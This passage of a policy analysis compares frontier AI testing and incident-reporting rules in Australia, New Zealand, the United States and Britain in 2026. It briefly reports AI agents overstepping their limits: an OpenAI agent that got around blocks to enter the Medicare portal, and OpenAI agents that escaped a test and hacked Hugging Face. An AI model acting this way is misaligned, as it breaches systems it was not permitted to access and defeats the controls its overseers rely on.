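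The known damage was small. Albanese first said he did not believe the agent had reached personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). In November he said it had obtained no personal details, and Marles said the data were aggregate figures that had since become public.

Albanese objected most to the delay. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that he was extremely concerned and thought the company had taken too long to reveal the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that emails and texts showed delays and worries in Canberra too.

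Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised again when he appeared before the parliamentary committee in early October. He said staff could now stop a training run if a model used the internet in a way it was not supposed to. He also said OpenAI would support a compulsory system for reporting such incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The company gave up little by then in offering that support, since opposing a reporting duty after a three-month silence would have been hard to defend.

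The breach exposed a weakness in the policy of relying on existing law. Hacking offences generally depend on what a person knew or intended, and here a company's software had got around the blocks on its own. Some Australian experts wanted prosecutors to charge OpenAI. When a reporter asked Albanese in November whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

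### The six duties of 10 November

Albanese announced the frontier plan in Canberra on 10 November 2026. It would apply to companies that develop the most advanced models and want to operate in Australia. The government has not said how it will decide which models qualify, so a developer near the boundary can't yet tell whether it would have to comply.

| Duty | Level on the scale | What the law will have to settle |
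|---|---|---|
| Keep security controls throughout development and deployment | None of its own | How strict the controls must be |
| Take responsibility for managing serious risks from models | None of its own | Which risks are serious |
| Allow independent evaluation of models | 4, if it happens before release | The timing and the depth of access |
| Report incidents to the government quickly | 3 | The deadline, and when it starts |
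| Publish a safety and security framework | 2 | What the framework must contain |
| Follow standards as the government updates them | Depends on the standard | Who can change the standards |

The duty to allow evaluation goes furthest. The AI Safety Institute would evaluate models itself, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), whereas Husic's guardrails might have let developers assess themselves. But if the duty is loosely worded, a company could satisfy it by giving the institute a few days with a model already on sale. The plan will reach level 4 only if the law requires access before release.

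A regulator separate from the testers would enforce the duties, with "significant penalties" for companies that broke them. The government has not announced the size of the penalties. Separating the two roles may make developers more open with the testers, who could not fine them, although the testers would presumably have to tell the regulator if a company refused to cooperate.

It also has not announced a power to stop a release, so the plan does not reach level 5. The plan could come close if compliance became a condition of doing business in Australia, because the regulator could then shut a company out of the market. The model would still be available in other countries, and Australians might find ways to use it.

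The institute will also need skilled staff. Prins Ralston, head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where those people were in the plan and how anyone would know they had the necessary skills. The question is fair, because the government announced the institute only a year ago and even the well-established British institute has struggled to finish its tests in the time developers give it.

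When it announced the duties, the government gave no date for the legislation and promised more consultation first. In July, before announcing these duties, Albanese had mentioned early 2027 for the wider standards. Australia remains at level 1 until Parliament passes a law.

### Incident reports and criminal law

The government had ordered a rapid review after learning of the breach and published the review's 18 recommendations with the plan. It kept the full report private, apparently for national security reasons. Albanese accepted every recommendation, but under several of them officials need only consider a change.

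The review asked officials to consider compulsory, time-limited incident reports when a model behaves against its developer's intentions or an AI agent causes a cyber incident. As EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out, the review set no reporting rule or start date. The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026) described the recommendation more strongly, as making such reports mandatory. Ministers did commit to compulsory reporting in the six duties.

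The reporting deadline could make a large difference, since New York's 72 hours and California's usual 15 days are both far shorter than the time OpenAI took in the Medicare case. But a deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident has no effect if nobody is looking for incidents. The duty on security controls therefore also matters for reporting, because it could require developers to monitor their agents closely enough to notice incidents.

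An Australian law should also cover models that a developer is still training or testing. Kwon's answer to the committee was about controls on training, and lawyers in Europe disagree over whether the AI Act covers incidents at that stage. Albanese's plan applies security controls to development as well as deployment, which suggests he wants to avoid the same dispute. The duty would be harder to enforce against a company that trains its models in the United States.

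The review also asked officials to look at criminal law. One option is to prosecute "egregious" breaches of the new rules. Another is an offence of failing to prevent harm, which would apply when a company's model caused harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company intended the harm. Australia already has an offence of this kind for foreign bribery.

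Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, compared an AI agent to a gun, saying nobody should be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". The comparison supports a duty to take care, but "reasonable steps" will be hard to define while developers are unsure how to keep agents from exceeding their instructions. A company could cite the government's standards as evidence of what was reasonable, which is a good reason to write the standards first.

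### The Coalition, the Greens and the independents

The parliamentary committee gives the best evidence of where the Coalition stood in late 2026. On 12 October it sent Albanese early advice. Its Labor chair, Jo Briskey, said all members had agreed on the advice even though some disliked the overall approach. The committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia.

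The condition on training would give Australia bargaining power. Britain's AI minister had worried that his country might lose access to American models if it passed a testing law. Australia has land and energy for data centres, so it could offer companies somewhere to train in return for early access to their models. But the offer would work only if companies wanted to train there, and it would not cover models they trained elsewhere.

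Jonno Duniam, the Liberal co-chair, told reporters that time was short if Australia wanted to control its own use of AI instead of taking orders from large technology companies or foreign powers. He also stressed payment for Australian authors and artists that day. His support for the committee letter shows a senior Liberal accepting independent safety checks, a shift from the Coalition's 2024 dissent, but it does not commit the Coalition to vote for Albanese's six duties.

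Pocock doubted that the committee was independent. He said an adviser in the prime minister's office had marked up the letter before the committee sent it, and had written "fine" beside some passages, as The Queenslander reported in *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026). Briskey and Duniam insisted they were working independently. If Pocock was right, the letter is also evidence of what Albanese's office was willing to accept a month before it announced its own plan.

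The final report came in late November, with more than 40 recommendations. They included a permanent parliamentary committee on AI and the safety regulator that Albanese had already announced, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The report also supported training frontier models in Australia, with conditions on the companies, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*.

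In a 69-page dissent, Pocock accused Labor and the Coalition of putting foreign AI companies ahead of Australians and said their promises of "leverage" were unrealistic, according to CPA's *Pocock* (2026), an article in the Communist Party of Australia's weekly. His most detailed demands were for a 5% levy on data centre revenue, a pause on new approvals, and no weakening of copyright. He wanted stricter safeguards than the main parties did, but he disagreed with them mostly about who would pay for the industry and who would profit from it.

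Labor can pass a law with the Greens' votes if the Coalition refuses to support it. The Greens have long wanted stronger AI rules than Labor, so the duties should pass the Senate unless the government ties them to something the Greens oppose, such as faster approval of data centres. British and Canadian ministers delayed their AI bills by tying them to unrelated disputes, and Albanese's wider standards give him many chances to do the same.

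### Did the breach cause the reversal?

The dates rule out the simplest account, in which an AI agent hacked Medicare and the government then decided to legislate.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2025 | The National AI Plan sets the guardrails aside |
| April 2026 | Ministers repeat that existing law is the foundation |
| 18 June 2026 | The OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal; the government does not know |
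| 15 July 2026 | Albanese announces AI standards, with a law expected in early 2027 |
| 24 July 2026 | The signals agency warns about AI agents |
| September 2026 | OpenAI tells the government about the breach |
| 12 October 2026 | The committee recommends independent checks |
| 10 November 2026 | Albanese announces the six duties and a regulator |

Albanese had promised legislation about two months before he could have heard of the breach, so other pressures must explain that decision. In July he spoke of jobs, foreign monopolies and global instability, and governments around the world had been worried since the spring about AI models that could hack.

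OpenAI's breach probably shaped the November plan. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) and White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* both describe the plan as a response to it. The timing of the disclosure supports this, since the government learned of the breach months late and then promised to make rapid reporting compulsory. The committee also cited the breach when it asked for stronger safeguards.

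Some of the six duties might have appeared without the breach. The Office of AI was already drafting standards, and published frameworks and incident reports were already familiar from California and Europe. The regulator and the criminal offences are easier to attribute to the breach, because ministers announced them while explaining how they would prevent another. Most likely, earlier pressure made Labor willing to legislate, and the breach made frontier developers the programme's first priority and a purely voluntary system hard to defend.

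Incidents do not have this effect everywhere. British ministers rejected compulsory testing the following month, after a year of similar warnings. But the Medicare breach involved a system that almost every Australian depends on, and it gave Albanese a named company to criticise. So far he has produced only a list of duties and a promise to consult, which is as far as Husic had got by September 2024. The next federal election is due by 2028, so Labor has time to pass a law, but it could also lose interest before then.

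### New Zealand's election policies

New Zealand's government never proposed guardrails, so its policy did not change as Australia's did. The coalition of National, ACT and New Zealand First, in office since late 2023, chose what ministers called a light-touch approach. Its AI strategy of July 2025 encouraged businesses to adopt AI and relied on existing laws on privacy, consumer protection and human rights. The strategy did not require frontier developers to test their models or disclose the results. Australia adopted the same policy five months later and has since begun to move away from it.

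The opposition parties offered more regulation at the election of 7 November 2026, but on different subjects. Labour promised an online safety regulator and rules for data centres, the Otago Daily Times reported in *Labour pledges online safety regulator, rules for data centres*. An online safety regulator covers what people see and do online, which may include harmful answers from a chatbot. Data centre rules usually concern electricity, water and land. Neither would by itself give officials test results from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the pledges do not move New Zealand up the scale.

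The Greens pledged to regulate AI itself, according to the Otago Daily Times' *'We don't work for AI'* (2026). For frontier models, such a pledge matters only as far as it puts duties on the companies that build them, all of which are abroad. Rules on how employers or government departments use AI would be easier for New Zealand to enforce and could help most voters more.

New Zealand, with about five million people, has little chance of persuading an American developer to accept a separate testing system. It could more easily adopt Australia's standards and ask for the same incident reports, which would cost a company almost nothing extra once it had prepared them for Australia. New Zealand's parties could not campaign on that idea because Albanese announced his plan three days after their campaign ended.

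## United States, 2026: the midterm campaign and the plans of the new Democratic majorities

At the start of 2026 the Trump administration wanted fewer rules for AI developers. It had repealed Biden's reporting requirement, it tested frontier models only by agreement with the companies, and it was preparing to challenge state AI laws in court. By December its officials had made one company take two models offline, three House Republicans had sponsored a bill requiring outside checks, and Democrats had won both chambers of Congress. Congress had still not passed a law requiring frontier developers to test their models.

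### From a cancelled order to a secret framework

White House policy began to change after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability. Officials drafted an executive order that would have given the government 90 days to review the most capable models (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but refused a few hours beforehand. The lobbying firm BGR wrote that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had reportedly raised concerns (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead (Binary Breakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026).

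He signed a milder version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are good enough at cyber attacks to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence or permit.

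Unlike a compute threshold, the order's threshold can cover a small model that is unusually good at hacking. But the NSA's benchmark is classified, so a developer cannot determine on its own whether its model qualifies. The threshold also does not cover other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, although CAISI could still test for those by agreement.

Officials had finished the voluntary framework by early August and discussed it with more than ten companies on 4 August. 高 (2026) reported in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the framework left out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. That is a large gap, because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, so testing before release matters more for these models than for those a company runs on its own computers.

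The White House showed the framework to the companies but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). That month a coalition of groups argued in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress needed to see the document while writing its own rules. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking benchmark could help developers train their models to pass it. The government could have kept the tests secret and still published who runs them, what access they get and what happens when a model does badly.

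### Export controls as a substitute for a testing law

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the export controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models. Anthropic had released Fable widely that week. A company with millions of online customers cannot easily check their nationality, so a ban on foreign users could work much like a ban on all users.

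Anthropic said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but under a transparent process set out in law, and complained that the directive did not specify the security concern. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. 高 reported that in late June OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models, at the government's request, to a few trusted partners whom officials approved one by one.

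These cases made federal testing harder to refuse, though it remained legally voluntary. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that a company could not really refuse once the White House saw a national security risk. The law firm Ropes & Gray took a similar view in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), whose subtitle describes a voluntary framework "with mandatory implications". There is no public evidence that the government restricted Anthropic's models because the company had refused a test. But after June, developers knew that officials could disrupt a launch, which gave them a good reason to cooperate beforehand.

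The administration's standing policy therefore stayed at level 1 on the scale of obligation, while its officials occasionally used something close to a level 5 power. Companies have trouble predicting what officials will do, and the public has little protection, because officials can overlook a dangerous model or restrict a safe one without explaining either decision. Five Democratic senators made a similar complaint before the August meeting, asking how the White House evaluated models and why it had restricted Anthropic's. They called for a public system set up by law.

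At the end of September, Trump met the heads of leading AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which calls for stronger internal controls, independent audits and a board committee to review progress. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The agreement is another level 1 commitment, and Trump still opposed legislation.

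The incident-reporting requirement that Trump's AI task force announced on 9 October went further. If it carries a penalty, it restores part of Biden's level 3 duty, though not the part on training plans and test results.

### The frontier bills in Congress

In 2025 most Republican leaders in Congress tried to stop state AI laws without first agreeing on a federal replacement. In 2026 a few Republicans offered federal duties in exchange for preempting state laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June.

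The 269-page draft would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also have stopped states from regulating AI model development for three years, while still letting them regulate how people used the models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" under the draft, with state attorneys general still able to enforce the standards.

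House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Industry, civil society and labour groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The draft would have overridden, among other laws, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data and has little to do with catastrophic risk.

Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill sorts developers by computation, revenue and spending, and each group also has the duties of the groups above it in this table:

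| Group | Who belongs to it | Main duties | Who checks | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report by the time of each release; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Commerce Department, for incidents | The public sees release reports; officials see incident reports |
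| Large frontier developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register | An outside auditor, every year | Officials, and the public with redactions |
| Very large frontier developers | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment | The verifier, which reports at least every six months | Commerce Department and the developer |

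Under the U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the verifier has a broader job than an auditor. An auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, which could be weak. The verifier judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, and can demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. If the verifier recommends changes, the company has 14 days to say what it will do, and the verifier then has a week to judge whether that response is adequate.

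The bill would reach levels 2 and 3 and part of level 4. A verifier could examine a model before release, but the bill does not require a new independent test before every release. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment after a serious incident or a major change to a model. The duties also cover models that a company uses only internally. It is unclear how far Europe's AI Act applies to such models.

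Part of the bill is also at level 5. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. The company could challenge the order at a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify it, and then in court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

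This would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic would have received written reasons if the government had used such an order in June. But officials could still have used export controls on a different ground, such as foreign access to sensitive technology, so the bill would not fully prevent a repeat.

In return, states could not impose new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports. The sponsors aimed this clause at laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but left states free to protect children and regulate how people use AI. State attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue companies that broke the reporting and verification rules. The sponsors' summary does not mention the three-year limit on preemption or the whistleblower protections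 that Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found in the June draft.

In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent audits of AI companies, called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far, after having criticised the draft. That judgement is fair for a bill with sponsors from both parties in the House. But Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 Senate bill was stricter on testing, because it put a government department in charge of it.

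The House had not voted on the FRONTIER Act by mid-September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, told reporters at the end of September that new technology had made the recommendations of an earlier House task force on AI obsolete, and that consensus was "elusive". Republican leaders had not joined Obernolte and his Republican co-sponsors in accepting binding rules.

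### The campaign

Democrats introduced more AI bills as the election approached. PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) linked the bills to pressure from voters worried about AI's effect on their communities. Many of those voters were concerned about data centres and electricity prices, so a candidate could campaign hard on AI without taking any position on testing models for dangers such as helping someone build a weapon.

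In October, four weeks before the vote, the safety campaign group Guardrails Action warned in a letter that politicians would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). This threat to candidates probably came too late to change many platforms. It may matter more in the next round of primaries, when a well-organised group can hurt an incumbent more easily.

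Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, made one of the campaign's clearer proposals on regulation when he called for an independent agency with the power to police AI developers. His proposal could fall anywhere from level 3 to level 5, depending on whether the agency could only demand information or could also stop a release. He won, but voters consider many other issues in a Senate election, so his victory shows little about what Michigan voters think of an AI agency.

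In October, Zoe Lofgren of California and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX (which owns xAI) to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI tools had taken unintended actions. The companies could decline because Democrats, then in the minority, could not issue subpoenas.

AI companies and investors funded both sides of the dispute over AI rules. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants a light national framework in place of state rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and was running for Congress in Manhattan. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which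 supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

These early sums suggest that opponents of state regulation began with more money, but they do not show how much either side had spent by November or whether the spending changed any result. Two leading developers, or their executives, were funding opposing campaigns, which makes it hard to describe the industry as a single lobby.

### What Democrats plan for 2027

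Democrats won both chambers on 3 November and will take control in January. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, described plans to require independent testing of advanced AI systems, protect consumers from higher electricity costs caused by data centres, and clarify when AI companies are liable for harm. Reuters attributed the plans to lawmakers, aides and advocates. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) noted that Reuters had not identified a specific bill.

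Some of these ideas already exist as legal text, while others are only intentions:

| Proposal | Politician | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) and four others | Full bill, July 2026 |
| Compulsory testing programme in the Energy Department | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Full bill, September 2025 |
| Easier lawsuits against AI developers | A House Democrat | Draft bill, October 2026 |
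| Measures against catastrophic risks | Maria Cantwell, top Democrat on the Senate commerce committee | Framework, October 2026 |
| Independent experts to evaluate leading models | Trahan | Plan described by her deputy chief of staff after the election |
| Independent AI agency | El-Sayed | Campaign proposal |
| Protection from higher electricity costs | Chuck Schumer, expected Senate majority leader | Stated priority for 2027 |

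Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported on the two October proposals, which appeared on the same day. Even the full bills will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Trahan's plan sounds much like the verification part of the FRONTIER Act, but her office did not tell Reuters whether she would keep the preemption clause. She accepted that clause when Republicans ran the House. As a member of the majority, she could drop it. That would please state legislators and many Democrats, but the bill might lose its Republican sponsors.

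Schumer's priority is energy costs, which voters notice every month. A new majority has limited time on the floor, so this priority could leave little room for testing. Lofgren, who wants to chair the House science committee, promised "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation", which commits her to very little.

Other members want much more than testing. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). This goes beyond the top of the scale, the power to stop a release, which would still let companies build the model. His demand may help Trahan by making compulsory audits look moderate, or hurt her if opponents treat every AI bill as a first step towards a ban.

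### What could become law under Trump

If every member votes, overriding a Trump veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators. With a bare Senate majority of 51, Democrats would need nine Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and 16 to override a veto. With a bare House majority of 218, they would need 72 Republicans for an override.

With their numbers in Congress, Democrats have almost no chance of enacting a testing law without Republican support before 2029. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that the probability of legislation was "much higher than people anticipate". He thought a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. The Medicare breach built support for legislation in Australia, but the prime minister there already wanted to legislate.

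Mills also suggested adding AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year. The annual defence bill is the obvious choice, since many Republicans support it and Trump would have to reject its military policy to reject a testing duty. This method can fail, as it did in 2025 when Republicans tried to use it for their pause on state AI laws. A testing duty would have a better chance if Congress presented it as part of national security policy, perhaps by making the existing 30-day review compulsory.

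The most plausible route is a trade in which Democrats agree to preempt state AI laws in return for audits, incident reports and verifiers, as in the FRONTIER Act. Trump still needs Congress if he wants a national framework that overrides those laws. OpenAI made a similar proposal in June, which Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls "reverse federalism" because it would turn recent and pending state laws into a national standard.

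According to 高, Anthropic opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as the state laws it replaces. The FRONTIER Act formally meets that condition for the largest companies, because it requires outside verifiers and lets officials suspend a model, and neither California nor New York does either. But much would depend on Trump's appointees, because a new under secretary of commerce would write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and license the verifiers, and could raise the thresholds so that fewer companies were covered. The bill's text gives the under secretary no power to lower the thresholds, even though more efficient training could bring dangerous abilities to models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

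The timetable is a further risk for Democrats. If Trump signed the bill on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 December. If the department then licensed the first suitable verifier at the end of January 2028, the largest developers could wait until the end of January 2029 to hire one, just after Trump leaves office. States would have lost some of their power to act long before the main federal safeguard took effect. Democrats could reduce this risk by delaying preemption until the verifiers start work.

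In January, Democratic committee chairs can call company executives to testify and subpoena test results and incident records, none of which requires Trump's signature. Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has said AI executives should testify under oath. A subpoena covers only what a committee asks for, so it is narrower than a reporting duty, and a company can fight it in court. It would still give the public more evidence than the secret framework has.

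### Objections to compulsory testing

Critics of testing laws often point to vague definitions. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers judge whether a company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could disagree completely, because nobody can measure either the benefits or the risk with confidence. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that disputes over definitions and scope have often held up legislation. To address this, the sponsors would have officials set minimum requirements and approve each verifier's methods in advance. That would make the rule clearer for companies but move the hardest decisions from Congress to a department whose leaders change with the president.

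A second worry is that compliance costs help the largest companies by burdening their smaller rivals. The sponsors tied most duties to spending for this reason, since a firm that can spend $10 billion on AI development can afford a verifier. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, argues that the spending test would let smaller firms use their time to build products. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill focused on a "handful of companies".

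The thresholds may be too generous. A company needs both high revenue and high spending to reach the upper groups, so a new laboratory with $20 billion from investors and no product would have only the basic duties. It could run a very powerful model internally without publishing a safety framework or paying for an audit. Congress could fix this by applying the additional duties to any company that met either threshold, or by using the spending threshold alone.

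Ben Lorica, a technology writer who is cautious about new regulation, argues in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026) that government agencies will struggle to hire enough experts, so private firms may have to do the testing. This could create a conflict of interest like the one before the financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and many bad securities received top grades. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and would let officials revoke a licence for misleading work. But developers would still choose their own verifier, and a strict one could lose customers. Having the Commerce Department assign verifiers, and pay them from a fee on developers, would remove most of the incentive to be lenient.

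Trump's main objection is that rules would slow American companies and make the country lose its lead. A long compulsory review could do that, particularly if a rival released a similar model during it. Lorica is sceptical but thinks short delays for safety tests are a reasonable compromise. Trump has already accepted the principle of a review of up to 30 days, and his officials kept Anthropic's models under export controls for 18 days. A predictable legal deadline might delay companies less than another unexplained directive.

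## Britain, autumn 2026: a new prime minister, pressure from Parliament and the refusal of compulsory testing

Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 without a general election, so Labour's latest election pledge on frontier AI was still its 2024 promise of binding regulation. By the end of November he was warning that people could lose control of the technology, and his ministers were seeking new powers over AI used in essential services. But on 6 December his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release.

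### New ministers and the October measures

Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been responsible for AI policy. Its science and innovation work went to the business department under Reynolds, who holds the post Starmer gave Peter Kyle in 2025. Kanishka Narayan remained AI minister but now attended Cabinet and worked from both the Cabinet Office and the business department.

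The Cabinet Office coordinates policy across government, which suits a risk that affects hospitals, banks and the armed forces at once. The business department is a less obvious choice to oversee frontier AI rules because it exists largely to attract investment. Canadian Conservatives had objected on similar grounds to giving their innovation minister control of AI regulation.

Parliament began pressing the new ministers in September. On the 4th, Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about the OpenAI agents that had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what companies had to report after such an incident and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She also called it a clear conflict of interest that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister,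 had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public research funding agency. Her complaint matters for testing policy because a government that relies on companies' goodwill needs to show that it can judge them independently.

Three days later, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. Such powers would count as level 5 on the scale of obligation if ministers could use them to stop a release.

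On 14 September a committee of MPs and peers criticised Labour's policy of regulating AI at the point of use. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that developers had far too much freedom to pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems, and that these organisations often have less money and are not best placed to spot the risks. According to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026), the committee wanted a new law covering the whole AI supply chain and an oversight body "with teeth". Its main concerns were discrimination, privacy and redress, but its argument about liability applies equally to frontier risks, since a hospital, for example, cannot test a model for the ability to deceive its operators.

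The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes measures that Narayan announced on 12 October. The government would extend two pilots in which frontier models had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in its own systems. Officials would prepare for a major AI agent incident, which could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for, and would work out how to identify and report near misses. They also promised later support for AI verification, which means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested a system.

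Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". He could only advise this, because he had no power to stop a release. He also said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." A minister had told the Lords almost the same thing in July, four days before Burnham took office, and both statements left ministers to decide what was necessary. Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, asked whether the pledges went far enough. The pledges changed nothing immediately for frontier testing, because the measures protected Britain against dangerous models without requiring developers to show that their models were safe.

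### The AI clause in the cyber bill

A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill covers the security of essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, and of the technology companies that serve them. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, ministers wanted to find out how AI security incidents happen and stop them from happening again. The government would then consult industry and introduce secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act.

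The amendment's critics saw a much larger change. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion article, argued that the amendment would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. On Smith's reading, officials could inspect a developer, test its systems and require it to test its models, with sanctions if it refused. The government could do this by treating the developer as a critical supplier to a company the bill already covers, such as an energy company or a data centre.

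Suppose a British electricity company uses an American model to help manage its network. If officials treated the model's developer as a critical supplier, they could inspect the developer and demand tests even though it has no office in Britain. The clause would probably not apply if the developer sold the model only as a consumer chatbot. It would also be of little use against a dangerous new model that no essential service had yet adopted.

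The clause therefore covers some models that a general testing law would cover, but it selects them by who depends on them rather than by how capable they are. For those models, it could bring Britain to level 3. Officials could go further by running tests themselves, but Britain would reach level 4 only if the later regulations let them test before release.

Smith's strongest objection was that the government had added the clause at the last stage at which Parliament could make substantial changes. She expected MPs and peers to have only one real chance to examine it, on 26 October. That is very little time to examine powers over foreign companies, when ministers would settle the details of those powers later. The government could fairly reply that the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents had happened only that summer and that a separate bill would have taken much longer. Limiting which developers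 the powers could cover would have answered much of Smith's criticism without delaying the clause.

The accompanying commitments included one safeguard for companies. Telecompaper reported that Britain would share information abroad only with the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, its intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A developer might hand over sensitive test results more readily if it knew which governments could see them.

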